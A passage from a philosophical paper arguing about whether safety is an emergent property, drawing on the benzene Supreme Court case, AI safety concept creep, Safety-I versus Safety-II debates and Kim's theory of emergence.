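A product can therefore become unsafe because of how people use it or because the standard changes. A toy might fail the European test because small children turn out to chew it, or because authorities decide to tolerate less risk of choking than before. Some phrases in these tests concern both use and standards. A heart implant's intended use, for example, determines both who receives it and how much good it can do them, so an implant that sometimes causes strokes could pass the American test for patients who would otherwise die and fail it for healthy people.

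The definitions also differ on whether existing products still count as safe after somebody invents a safer one, such as a table saw that stops its blade when it touches skin. Guide 51 recommends reviewing the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes improvements affordable. The European regulation does not treat a product as dangerous just because a less risky one exists, although assessors may consider the state of the art. An ordinary saw might therefore become unsafe under a standard revised in this way but remain safe under the European regulation.

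Any definition of safety based on acceptability has a problem once benefits are considered. A patient who will certainly die without an operation may reasonably accept a one-in-five chance of dying during it, but the surgeon would hardly call the operation safe. People may therefore accept a risk for its benefits without regarding it as safe. The schema allows for this, because a standard can limit the risk without regard to the benefits.

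### The benzene case

Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for safety at work, cut the limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. According to the US Supreme Court's summary of the case, OSHA had not found that exposure to 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia. It reasoned from deaths at much higher exposures, and its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe. Employers therefore had to reduce exposure as far as was feasible.

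Industry groups challenged the rule, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court struck it down. Justice John Paul Stevens, in an opinion that only some of the majority joined, wrote that OSHA first had to find that the workplaces were unsafe, meaning that they threatened workers with a significant risk of harm. He added that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe.

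Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times as large as the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

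The disputed risk may have been close to Stevens's upper figure of one in a thousand. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the levels of the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, roughly one worker in 2,000 would die from it over a 45-year career. That is half of Stevens's figure, so we cannot tell from his examples whether the workplaces were safe, and he expressly declined to decide.

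Stevens considered three possible reasons why OSHA had rejected the witness's estimate. OSHA might have believed that more people would die than the witness said, that even two deaths every six years were too many, or that the law required the most protective feasible limit, however few lives it saved. The first reason concerns the facts, while the other two concern the standard. Stevens objected that OSHA had made no findings to support its limit on either of the first two grounds, which left only the third and most drastic.

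Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that facts can establish how large a risk is but not, by themselves, whether it is tolerable. Stevens agreed in a footnote, writing that OSHA needed substantial evidence that a risk existed, but that its decision to call the risk "significant" would rest largely on policy. Their agreement is good support for the second premise because they disagreed about the outcome of the case.

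### Changing the standard and learning about harm

OSHA tried again with *Benzene* (1987), which cut the limit to an average of 1 ppm over eight hours and set a separate limit of 5 ppm for short exposures. The Code of Federal Regulations still contained both limits in 2026. A factory with a steady 5 ppm of benzene in its air complied with the old limit but exceeded the new eight-hour limit.

An agency sets a limit in parts per million by combining a view about how much risk is acceptable with an estimate of how much harm each concentration does. A change in either could move the limit, so the limit itself isn't a standard in the schema's sense.

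Knowledge about benzene improved. In 1974, NIOSH, the federal research institute for occupational safety, said only that benzene might cause leukaemia. By 1976 it had more definitive data and recommended a limit of 1 ppm. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) attributes the 1987 limit partly to further data.

The evidence had improved, but the standard for acting on it had become less demanding. In 1978 OSHA was willing to act against any risk of cancer, subject to feasibility, whereas after 1980 it had to show that the risk was significant. OSHA arrived at 1 ppm both times.

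If we apply the same standard throughout, a factory that exposed its workers to a significant risk in 1950 was already unsafe then, whether or not anyone had evidence of the harm. Guide 51 is inconsistent on this point. Its formal definition concerns risk, but elsewhere it describes "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause harm. The formal definition is better because, under the other description, a company could keep its factory safe by never investigating what its chemicals do.

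### A concept that describes and evaluates

When we call something safe, we are partly describing it. We are also judging what matters, because safety, for Hansson, concerns events that it is "morally right to avoid". Suppose that an explosive charge is certain to bring down an empty tower block. The collapse is a success if the owner wants the block gone, but a serious loss if the city has listed it as a monument. We could not work out which it was from a physical description of the explosion, even a complete one.

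Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as cruelty and courage do. Niklas Möller argues that safety is also thick. To predict which things people call unsafe, we would have to understand what people want to protect, as well as any physical pattern those things share.

In a 2006 article, Möller, Hansson and Peterson deny that safety is simply the opposite of risk. They distinguish an absolute sense, in which a safe thing poses no risk, from a relative sense that allows some. They also set a minimum severity, below which an unwanted event is not a safety issue. A pen that leaks on people's shirts is a nuisance but not unsafe. They think safety depends on the severity and probability of harm, and also on how uncertain we are about them.

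Hansson uses an imaginary ship to argue that uncertainty matters to safety. Calculations show that the ship is almost certain never to sink and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would still include them, because the calculations might be wrong. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half of the people on board because its builders trusted its watertight compartments.

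We can agree about the lifeboats without accepting that uncertainty is part of safety, because the engineer may just recognise that people make mistakes and that an improbable disaster can still happen. If uncertainty were part of safety, a ship would become safer when a second engineer confirmed the calculations, even though it would be no less likely to sink. That seems wrong to me, though a regulator can reasonably demand the check. The American rule on devices similarly requires valid scientific evidence as well as a favourable balance of benefits and risks.

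### Whether this makes safety subjective

Safety can depend on what people find acceptable without being only a matter of opinion, because whether something meets a standard can be a matter of fact even when people chose the standard. If a council lowers the speed limit on a road from 80 to 50 kilometres per hour, a driver who still does 60 is now speeding, whatever he thinks of the decision. Similarly, the chance that a chemical plant will kill one of its neighbours this year is either above one in a million or not, though it may be very hard to find out which.

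This reply is less convincing when the standard is vague. Two honest inspectors could have the same figures and disagree about whether a risk is "significant" or whether a product offers "a high level of protection". Guide 51's reference to the values of society raises a further difficulty, because it makes safety depend on attitudes, though society's rather than the speaker's. A society that is deeply divided, as many are about nuclear power, may have no single set of values for a standard to use.

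People who disagree about safety seem to contradict each other, which is puzzling if each is using a different standard. In the benzene case, one trade union wanted a limit of 0.5 ppm for oil refineries, while industry groups fought a limit of 1 ppm. If each side had meant only "safe by our standard", both could have been right, with nothing to argue about. But they were partly arguing about which standard the law should impose, and measuring benzene could not have settled that.

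Perhaps some standards are wrong. A mine owner who doesn't count miners' deaths as losses has a standard, but meeting it doesn't make his mine safe. Hansson's phrase "morally right to avoid" suggests that safety requires a morally defensible standard, and there might be only one for any given situation. The second premise would then need rewording, since the mine would be safe *by the owner's standard* without being safe. But the physical facts about the mine still wouldn't be enough to determine whether it was safe, because we would also need to know what risk to miners is morally acceptable.

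Judging which of two things is safer depends less on standards than judging whether either is safe. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) reports that people often use "safe" in its comparative form in everyday English, which suggests that safety is a matter of degree. If two aircraft differ only in how often they crash, the one that crashes less often is safer by any standard that counts crashes as losses, so we don't have to decide how many crashes are acceptable. But if one of them kills fewer passengers and more people on the ground, we need a standard for weighing these deaths against each other.

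### Manheim's argument about AI

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argued in 2023 that we can call a system safe only if somebody has specified what would make it unsafe. Engineers verify a system by checking it against requirements. Without requirements, the system cannot fail the check, so it cannot meaningfully pass either. For example, if a manufacturer rates a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, engineers can test whether the rod meets that rating. Manheim thought AI language models had no comparable specification. Testers could look for known kinds of failure, but nobody had specified what the models must not do or where people must not use them.

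A car with this rod in it would be just as safe if the written standard did not exist, because the document does not affect the strength of the metal. Similarly, European law presumes that products conforming to published standards are safe, but authorities can still act if there is evidence that a product is dangerous. Manheim's point still holds if "specified" does not have to mean "written down", because anyone who calls the rod safe must have some idea of what would count as its failing and how much risk of failure is too much.

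Manheim also says that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating its safe uses and verifying them against a relevant standard. This doesn't follow from the rest of his argument, because if "safe" is meaningless without a standard, then "unsafe" is too. His conclusion makes more sense as a claim about who should bear the burden of proof. In the benzene case, Stevens required OSHA to show that workplaces were unsafe, and contrasted this with pesticide law, which requires manufacturers to show that their products are still safe. Manheim would in effect treat AI developers like pesticide manufacturers, and one could support that policy without accepting his view about the meaning of "safe".

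### The widening meaning of AI safety

Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened in discussions of AI. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts of harm tend to expand. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It came to include aggression among adults at work, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because it adds a new kind of case. Vertical creep adds milder cases, as when "bullying" came to include single or unintended acts.

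Safety engineers have traditionally been concerned with harm to human health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli find that the concept of safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risks from future AI. They find that it has also crept vertically, because researchers now consider users' moods and emotional wellbeing, where previously only severe psychological injury would have counted. A biased hiring program that injures nobody could be safe by the traditional standard but unsafe by the wider one, without any change to its code or to the company using it.

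Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists mainly of statements by governments, research institutes and individual researchers. These show that influential people use "safety" in the wider sense, but not how common this is. Fearnley and Habli also acknowledge that they are partly comparing two fields rather than two periods. It is strange to treat existential risk as a new kind of harm, because human extinction would kill everyone, and death has always been a central concern of safety engineers. They have a better case when they note that worries about existential risk include the loss of human autonomy, which people could suffer without anyone dying.

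The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that "safety" now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making OSHA responsible for preventing discrimination at work. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this broader meaning is good overall. They see one benefit, which is that developers will have to state more clearly which harms they mean in their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

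Standards can also become narrower. An early version of the 1970 law that OSHA enforces would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked what this would mean for employees bitten by mosquitoes in Florida or black flies in Minnesota, and Congress changed "any" to "material". This was vertical creep in reverse, since the standard now excluded minor harms although the hazards had not changed.

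### Dependence on standards and emergence

A property can depend on a standard whether or not it is emergent. A lift is overloaded if its passengers weigh more than a limit chosen by the manufacturer, and finding out requires only adding up their weights. Congestion on a motorway also depends on a standard, since it means that traffic is moving more slowly than a speed the authorities have chosen, but the slow traffic results from the way the cars interact.

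The role of values does not make safety more emergent, let alone strongly emergent. Strong emergence requires a gap between the parts and the whole, but the gap here is between facts and values. Nobody could deduce how many deaths are acceptable from a complete description of a reactor's parts, which sounds like the irreducibility that Broad had in mind. But a complete description of the whole reactor wouldn't be enough either, even if it included everyone the reactor would ever kill.

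A defender of the strong objection could also use the gap between facts and values to argue that safety cannot arise from a reactor's components, because no arrangement of valves determines what death rate is acceptable. The components indeed don't determine the limit, but once somebody has chosen one, whether the reactor meets it in a given environment depends on how the catalyst, the cooling water and the alarms work together. Whether evaluative concepts can be reduced to functional ones is a separate question, which matters for Kim's theory.

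The reactor can have a property whose definition specifies the environment, like the processor's property of being safe *if operated in Belgium*. The definition can also specify a limit on deaths, as in *causes less than one death per million hours when operated in these conditions*. The reactor would still have this property if a regulator halved the acceptable death rate. The property is neither extrinsic nor relative to a standard that people might change, so premise 7 gives no reason to deny that it is emergent.

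## Safety as something a system does

The objection's third premise is that safety concerns what a system does in operation and not only what it is made of. This resembles a slogan from resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how people keep complex work going when conditions change. Hollnagel (2008) writes in *From protection to resilience* that "safety is something a system does, rather than something a system has". He credits the idea to a 2006 book he edited with David Woods and Nancy Leveson, who has since become one of his harshest critics.

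Someone who denies that safety is emergent might appeal to the slogan that safety is something a system does. If the slogan is right, perhaps safety isn't a property at all, and so can't be an emergent one. Whether this argument works depends on what the slogan means and whether Hollnagel's own theory supports it.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel contrasts two ideas of safety. A system is safe under Safety-I when as few things as possible go wrong, and under Safety-II when as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, apply the contrast to healthcare. A task that fails once in 10,000 attempts succeeds 9,999 times, but investigators study only the failure. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a version for air traffic control, reports that airlines had 75 accidents, 15 of them fatal, in 37.5 million flights in 2012.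 It also criticises Safety-I because a perfectly safe system, by that definition, would leave safety managers with nothing to measure.

Safety-I and Safety-II explain accidents differently. In Safety-I, something goes wrong because a component has failed, whether a machine, a procedure or a person, and the remedy is to find the faulty component and fix it. In Safety-II, success and failure both come from the adjustments people make because written instructions never fit the situation exactly. People are short of time and information, so these adjustments are approximate. They are nearly always good enough, but occasionally they aren't and something goes wrong.

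*The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital emergency department whose work instructions assume that it has enough capacity for its patients. In practice, the number of ambulances and the number of free beds elsewhere in the hospital vary from hour to hour. Clinicians cope by ordering tests early, switching between patients while they wait for results, deciding who can safely wait, and borrowing space in an assessment unit. The paper also describes an experienced hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, around the time of an operation. If a treatment plan looked unusual, the secretary phoned the doctors to ask whether they had intended it, although this was not formally part of the job.

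### Activity, record or capacity

The slogan that safety is something a system does could mean that safety is an activity, a record of outcomes, or a capacity that shows in performance. We can test these readings on a system that is switched off and on one that has avoided accidents only by luck.

Suppose first that safety is an activity, such as the constant adjusting in the emergency department. Then a clinic that has closed for the night has no safety, because no one is adjusting anything, although nobody is in danger there. Hollnagel and his co-authors themselves mention that airlines cancel flights in bad weather, and that the whole system can shut down, as it did when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010. One could reply that the air transport system was doing something when it grounded the aircraft. That is true, but each parked aircraft was safe while doing nothing.

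The activity reading seems to handle luck better, because it does not count as safe a department that ignores its problems and happens to lose no patients. However, some adjustments are dangerous. Leveson describes people who adjust their work by skipping steps in a procedure to save time, see nothing bad happen, and conclude that the steps were unnecessary. Safety would have to be the activity of adjusting *well*, and we would still need to define "well".

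The second possibility is that safety is a record of outcomes. EUROCONTROL encourages this reading by treating safety as higher the more things go right. But a machine that is switched off has no accidents and no successes, so its record earns both a perfect score and the worst possible one.

Luck is an even bigger problem for this reading. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. The cause was a design flaw combined with gradual changes in how the operator worked. Leveson argues that a run without losses changes only our perception of the risk, unless overconfidence makes people careless and increases the risk. Such a record can be weak evidence of safety, since a machine with a one-in-500 chance of an overdose per treatment would still have about a 55% chance of getting through 300 treatments without one.

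An accident-free record is still evidence of safety, and a long one can be good evidence. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, objects to a saying popular with Hollnagel's allies, that the absence of accidents does not indicate the presence of safety. He replies that if people report accidents honestly, having none suggests that an organisation is doing the right things. He is right, but the Therac-25 shows that a system with a clean record can still be unsafe. Honest reporting is also hard to guarantee. According to Leveson, when agencies in some industries rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents, the number of reports fell while serious accidents increased.

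The remaining reading, safety as a capacity, handles both cases better. A sleeping pianist keeps her ability to play, and a clinic closed overnight can keep its ability to treat people safely. The lucky department never had that ability. This reading also fits most of what Hollnagel says. He defines Safety-II as an ability to succeed under varying conditions, and in 2008 he divided resilience into four abilities: responding to threats, monitoring what is going on, anticipating trouble and learning from experience. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate these with a hospital in the COVID-19 pandemic, which monitors admissions and staff sickness, changes rotas to create capacity, forecasts the next wave of infections, and reviews how it handled the last one.

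But an ability is something a system has, and Hollnagel introduces the four abilities as ones that a system or organisation "must have". If capacity is the best reading, safety is a property after all, and the slogan is wrong when taken literally. It is more sensible to read it as meaning that designers can't install safety once and then leave it alone. In the same paper, Hollnagel argues that "safety by design" has to be complemented by "safety by management", because organisations do not behave like machines and nobody can specify everything their members will have to do.

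Even the capacity reading does not cover everything we call safe. The foam block from a children's play area can't adjust to anything, and a chemical plant with an empty tank is safer than one with a full tank and a very resilient staff. An airliner with a cracked wing is safe in a locked hangar but unsafe in the air with passengers, which the schema explains by the difference in environment and standard. The ability to adapt is therefore one source of safety among several. It matters most in places like emergency departments, which often can't postpone their work when conditions are bad. Hollnagel and his co-authors accept that well-engineered systems need only small adjustments.

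The slogan therefore gives some support to premise 3 of the objection, but it adds no new argument that safety isn't a property. The capacity is also extrinsic in the same way that a city's vulnerability to bombing is. Two identical emergency departments could differ in their ability to cope if only one had other hospitals nearby to take its patients.

### Going right and going wrong

Leveson's main complaint about Safety-II is that "going right" and "going wrong" are too vague for engineering. If a chemical plant goes right when it meets its daily quota and goes wrong when it releases toxic chemicals, it could produce more chemicals and more pollution at the same time, so an increase in what goes right need not reduce what goes wrong. A hospital might count it as going right when patients enjoy their meals, or when it raises profits by employing fewer people, but employing fewer people is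 more likely to harm safety than to improve it.

Defining "going right" more narrowly, as the absence of accidents, creates a different problem. Hollnagel has written that it is more important that things go right than that they do not go wrong. Leveson points out that, under this definition, he is saying that avoiding accidents is more important than avoiding accidents.

Safety-II depends on standards as much as Safety-I does, because it needs them to tell successes from failures. In a fixed number of attempts, such as the 10,000 that included 9,999 successes, more successes mean fewer failures if every attempt either goes right or goes wrong. But a batch of chemicals can meet the quota and also poison a river. To count it as a failure, we need a rule that no amount of production makes up for poisoning a river, and that rule is a standard in the schema's sense.

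Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reports a related criticism that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once somebody defines the boundaries of success. This seems correct about the goal, because preventing the one failure in 10,000 is the same as achieving the last success in 10,000. Safety-II still differs in its advice to study ordinary work as well as accidents.

Leveson doubts that this advice is worth much. She says investigators already know why brakes usually stop a car, because engineers designed them to, and need to find out why the brakes did not stop it this time. Her argument is convincing for brakes, but nobody designed the secretary's checklist. A hospital that studied only its accidents might never learn that the checklist existed, and could abolish the secretary's post without realising it was removing a safeguard.

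Leveson also says she can't work out what Hollnagel means when he claims that things happen in the same way whether the outcome is good or bad. One of her own cases seems to illustrate it. A nurse did not give a patient a particular drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted, but this new kind of operation required it. Nobody had told the nurse, the doctor was confused about who was responsible, and everyone assumed that someone else was giving the drug. The nurse did the same thing as on the days when things went right. Leveson would answer that the hospital's procedures had not kept up with the new operation, and that investigators needed to look at that change. That is also true, and the investigation she describes recommended changes to procedures, communication and the assignment of responsibility. Hollnagel's claim is more plausible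 about individuals' actions than about everything that leads to an accident.

Cooper's criticisms are broader and more uneven in quality. He calculates that if 99.9% of America's roughly 125 million workers got through a year without being killed, 125,000 would still die. The actual number in 2019 was 5,333. His calculation shows that a very high success rate can hide a terrible number of failures, but Hollnagel doesn't recommend settling for 99.9%. Cooper also uses deep-sea fishing as an example of resilience engineering in practice. Skippers decide for themselves when conditions are too dangerous, and many carry on regardless, whereas formal safety structures halve the rate of fatal incidents. This is a valid warning about leaving safety to the judgement of people under commercial pressure. But a skipper who won't stop in a storm may not have the abilities Hollnagel describes, which include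 anticipating trouble.

His strongest point is about evidence. In 2020 he cited a review of 472 works on resilience engineering and said it reported none that showed an effect on safety performance. Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, largely concede this. They write that studies using Safety-II to develop and test improvements in healthcare seem scarce, and that those who analyse everyday work often struggle to show that it has improved.

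Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man because no industry in the past 150 years has relied mainly on waiting for accidents and then reacting. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before anyone gets infected. Haavik observes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label "Safety-I". Verhagen and colleagues accept that one could see the label as an oversimplification, but they argue that Safety-I and Safety-II are complementary. Checklists and strict routines suit predictable work, such as in a highly specialised clinic, while patients with several interacting illnesses need staff who can depart from the routine. The white papers on healthcare and air traffic control also recommend combining the two approaches.

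When Cooper's article appeared in print in 2022, its highlights included the more philosophical argument that resilience is an epiphenomenon and not a system property, so "Safety-II cannot exist as a concept". An epiphenomenon is a by-product that has no effects of its own. But we have concepts of many by-products, such as engine noise, and of many things that aren't properties, such as surgery. Cooper's better argument, in the article itself, is that an "ability to succeed" describes a means of achieving a goal. The empty tank supports this argument because it makes a plant safer without giving anyone a new ability.

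### Functional resonance

It is difficult to use Safety-II to argue against emergence, because Hollnagel thinks outcomes are emergent. Emergence is one of the four principles of his method for analysing work, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* calls both failures and normal performance "emergent rather than resultant", because nobody can explain either only by what specific components did.

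To apply the method in Hollnagel's *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018), an analyst first lists the functions that an activity requires, such as triaging a patient, and describes each under six headings. The analyst then works out how much the performance of each function can vary, and looks at how the functions depend on each other to see where their variations might combine. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to damp the harmful combinations or encourage the useful ones.

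Functional resonance is Hollnagel's term for a noticeable change in performance that arises when several small, everyday variations coincide. The name comes from resonance in physics, as when small pushes at the right moments send a child on a swing higher and higher, although no single push would do much. Hollnagel chose "functional" over "stochastic" (random) because people's adjustments have some regularity.

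An imaginary evening in the emergency department shows why the regularity matters. The waiting room fills up, and five doctors each respond sensibly by ordering blood tests early. The laboratory receives all the samples at once and falls behind. The doctors see other patients while they wait, and a nurse moves one of the first patients to the assessment unit to free a bed. That patient's result shows an urgent problem, but it arrives late and goes to a doctor who is busy elsewhere and thinks the patient is still in the old bed. Each person did what works on most evenings. The doctors' adjustments coincided because they were all reacting to the same crowd.

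Everything in the example has a cause, even though Hollnagel describes outcomes of this kind as "non-causal (emergent)", which sounds like a claim of radical novelty. The result was late because the laboratory was overloaded, and the laboratory was overloaded because five doctors had the same idea. Similarly, a physicist can calculate a swing's motion from the timing and strength of the pushes. But the laboratory example contains no broken component or single error to which an investigator could trace the harm.

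This seems to be all that Hollnagel means. He and his co-authors write that emergence is not magic and that what happened can still be explained, though not by decomposing the system and tracing a chain of causes back to its start. Some of the causes may have existed only briefly. Their examples are a nurse with a headache, a doctor whose daughter was getting married, and two departments quarrelling over resources that day. Such conditions are still causes, but an investigator who arrives a month later has to reconstruct them and can't find them as one might find a cracked pipe.

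Hollnagel's other reason for talking about emergence is that many systems are "intractable". People only partly understand how these systems work, describing them takes a lot of detail, and the systems change before anyone can finish the description. These are obstacles for whoever is describing the system. Hollnagel never makes Broad's claim that even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough.

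Researchers have also built calculations on Hollnagel's method, which would make little sense if functional resonance were strongly emergent. *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hirose, 2020) develops simulation models of emergent behaviour, and *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2024) extends the method to model it quantitatively. If only a simulation can reveal that a set of adjustments will combine badly, the result would even meet Bedau's strict test for weak emergence. Hollnagel is therefore much closer to Leveson on this point than their quarrel suggests, since she too attributes emergent outcomes to interactions that people can explain.

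A critic could still object that Hollnagel treats outcomes as emergent, whereas safety, on the best reading of his slogan, is an ability. But the ability also seems to arise from interactions. No single doctor or nurse has the department's ability to cope with a crowded evening, because it depends on whether their adjustments fit together. Five excellent doctors who all send their samples at once may cope worse than five ordinary ones who take turns.

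Going back to the activity reading wouldn't help the critic either. Flocking is weakly emergent, and it is something that starlings do.

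## Why Kim's account of emergence leaves out relational properties

The strong objection depends on premise 7, that no property that is extrinsic or relative to standards is ever emergent. The best philosophical support for this premise comes from Jaegwon Kim. In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), he tried to work out what Broad and other British philosophers of the early twentieth century had meant by "emergent", and whether anything fits their description. Kim sets extrinsic properties aside early in the article, and later argues that a property is not emergent if we can define it by what it does. He was not thinking about safety, but either move might exclude it.

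### Systems with the same microstructure

Kim supposes that every physical object has one complete description at the smallest scale, covering its basic particles, their intrinsic properties, and the relations that hold them together in a structure. His principle is that two systems with the same microstructure, in this sense, also share all their other properties. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. For example, colour supervenes on microstructure if two objects could not differ in colour without differing in microstructure.

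Taken literally, the principle is false, because two identical boulders can be at different distances from Boston. In a note, Kim therefore restricts it to intrinsic properties, excluding extrinsic, relational and historical ones such as "being 50 miles to the south of Boston".

Like the early emergentists, Kim divides the properties that supervene on microstructure into emergent ones and "resultant" ones, such as mass, which someone could predict from complete knowledge of the microstructure. This division leaves out extrinsic properties, so they cannot be emergent on his account. Since two identical guns can differ in safety, his account seems to exclude safety as well as distance from Boston.

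Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, defends the requirement more fully. He discusses a "radical" kind of emergence, described by the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, in which the parts of a whole and their arrangement do not determine whether it has the emergent property. Two systems could then match molecule for molecule even though only one was a live mouse. Kim doubts that this is emergence. If the same arrangement of nerve cells sometimes came with pain and sometimes didn't, without any pattern, we would have no more reason to say that pain emerges from that arrangement than to say that it occurs at random across brain states.

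That is a good argument about pain, but it doesn't apply to the guns. Whether a gun is dangerous isn't random, because it depends on whether anyone is likely to be in the bullet's path. Kim has shown that an emergent property must depend on something in a regular way, but not that this something must lie entirely inside the system.

In his note, Kim excludes extrinsic properties because they would make his principle false for an uninteresting reason. He does not argue that they cannot emerge, and excluding them does not imply it. If the exclusion meant that extrinsic properties cannot be emergent, it would also mean that they cannot be resultant. Weight, the standard example of a non-emergent property, would then not be resultant either, because it depends on gravity and is therefore extrinsic.

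Another remark in the same note is more useful to the strong objection. Kim says he is tacitly assuming that a system's intrinsic properties determine its causal powers, meaning what it can bring about. He also considers it central to emergentism that emergent properties bring new causal powers into the world. Together, these claims do give an argument for premise 7, since an extrinsic property would add no causal powers and so could not be emergent.

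McKitrick's example of the key and the changed lock counts against Kim's assumption. Kim mentions this assumption only in passing and does not defend it. Park's reply to McKitrick does not save the assumption, because the reply proves too much.

### Defining a property by what it does

Kim also requires an emergent property to be irreducible to the properties it depends on. He explains reduction with the example of the gene, which takes three steps:

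1. Define the property by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A gene is whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring.
2. Find what fills the role. It took biologists many years to discover that DNA does.
3. Explain how it does so. Molecular biology describes how DNA encodes and passes on genetic information.

Someone who has completed these steps can explain why an organism has genes, and could have predicted it from facts about molecules alone. Kim contrasts this with knowing only a correlation. If doctors have always found pain alongside a certain brain state, they can predict that the next patient in that state will be in pain, but they can't explain why the state comes with pain rather than an itch. Properties that are emergent in Kim's sense can be predicted only from correlations like this one.

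Kim concludes that we can reduce a property if, and only if, we can define it by its causal role. Defining the property is a philosophical task, and the rest is science. If he is right, very little is emergent. He thinks the early emergentists were mostly wrong about chemistry and biology, and that the best remaining candidates are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. He calls these qualities intrinsic "if anything is", and he thinks defining them by their causes and effects would leave out the feeling.

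Safety seems to go through the three steps without much trouble, and danger is the easiest place to start. For the first step, we can adapt the schema: a system is unsafe, in a given environment and by a given standard, if something about it makes a loss more likely than the standard allows. For the second, in the English batch reactor, a computer that could freeze the controls when there was catalyst in the reactor and too little cooling water fills this role. The third step is ordinary chemistry and engineering. The reaction gives off heat, the water cannot remove it fast enough, and the reactor overheats and releases its contents.

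We can then derive the reactor's lack of safety in the way that Kim derives a patient's pain, with an invented fact about likelihood to complete the example:

- The computer freezes every control when it receives a fault signal.
- If the signal arrives just after the computer has added catalyst, the reactor overheats and releases its contents.
- Signals arrive at such moments often enough for the chance of a release to exceed the standard's limit.
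- By definition, a reactor is unsafe if the chance of a release exceeds that limit.
- The reactor is therefore unsafe.

The fourth line is a definition, and Kim points out that a derivation can use definitions freely because they add no facts. The other premises are about computers, valves, chemicals and how often faults occur. The derivation doesn't require an unexplained law connecting reactors of this type with a further property of being unsafe, so the reactor's lack of safety is not emergent by Kim's criterion.

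Safety itself is a little harder to fit in, because it is largely the absence of danger, and things can lack danger in many ways. A foam block is safe because it is soft, and a chemical tank because it is empty. Kim is wary of negative properties. He thinks being red is a real property but being non-red is not, since the things that aren't red include yellow things, numbers and thoughts. He also suggests that when very different things fill the same causal role, we may do better to drop the property and keep only the concept, which can still be indispensable in practice. If safety is only a concept that groups different things together, it is neither an emergent property nor a resultant one.

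### Relational definitions and extrinsic properties

According to Kim, defining a property by its causal role makes it "nonintrinsic and relational". To be a gene, for example, is to stand in certain causal relations, whatever else a gene is. Kim doesn't claim the converse, that we can define every relational property by its causal role. Being 50 miles south of Boston is relational, but its definition mentions a distance and a direction, and no causes or effects. So it doesn't follow from Kim's claim that relational properties as such can't be emergent, a conclusion that would be close to premise 7.

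Being a gene is relational without being extrinsic, like the danger inside the English reactor. Two identical cells under the same laws of nature both have genes, because the DNA in each can do the same work.

Kim's criterion would exclude safety even if safety were entirely intrinsic. The earlier example, causing less than one death per million hours when operated in stated conditions, is neither extrinsic nor relative to a standard that people might change. Since this property is defined by what the reactor does, we can reduce it, and by Kim's criterion it isn't emergent. So Kim's criterion supports the strong objection's conclusion, but not because safety depends on the environment or on standards.

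The paper could try to apply both of Kim's requirements, supervenience and irreducibility, at once. Kim states each of them relative to a base, the set of properties from which the emergent property is supposed to arise. If the base for a gun's safety contains only properties of the gun's parts, safety does not supervene on it and so fails the first requirement. If the base also includes properties of the surroundings, safety supervenes on it once we have fixed a standard, but we can then reduce safety to this larger base, so it fails the second.

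This is the best case against the emergence of safety that one can build from Kim's work, but it isn't an argument for premise 7. Suppose how pain feels depended partly on the magnetic field around a person's head. The feeling would be extrinsic, since two people with identical bodies could feel different pains in different fields. But if Kim is right about feelings, we still could not define this one by its causal role. If the base included the magnetic field, the feeling would meet both of his requirements for emergence. An extrinsic property could therefore be emergent even by Kim's strict criterion. That criterion excludes safety because we can define safety by its causal role.

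### When part of the explanation lies outside

Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, points out that in Kim's model the same object has both the causal role and whatever fills it. For example, Jones is in pain because Jones has a brain state that does what pain does. The reactor fits this pattern fairly well, because the unsafe reactor also contains the badly programmed computer.

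A fireworks store behind a blast wall does not fit Kim's account, because the wall that makes the store safe for its neighbours is not part of it. The gun in the desert fits even less well, because the absence of other people keeps it from causing a loss. Kim's account of microstructure includes only a system's particles, their intrinsic properties and the relations among them, so the store's property of standing behind a wall isn't available as a filler.

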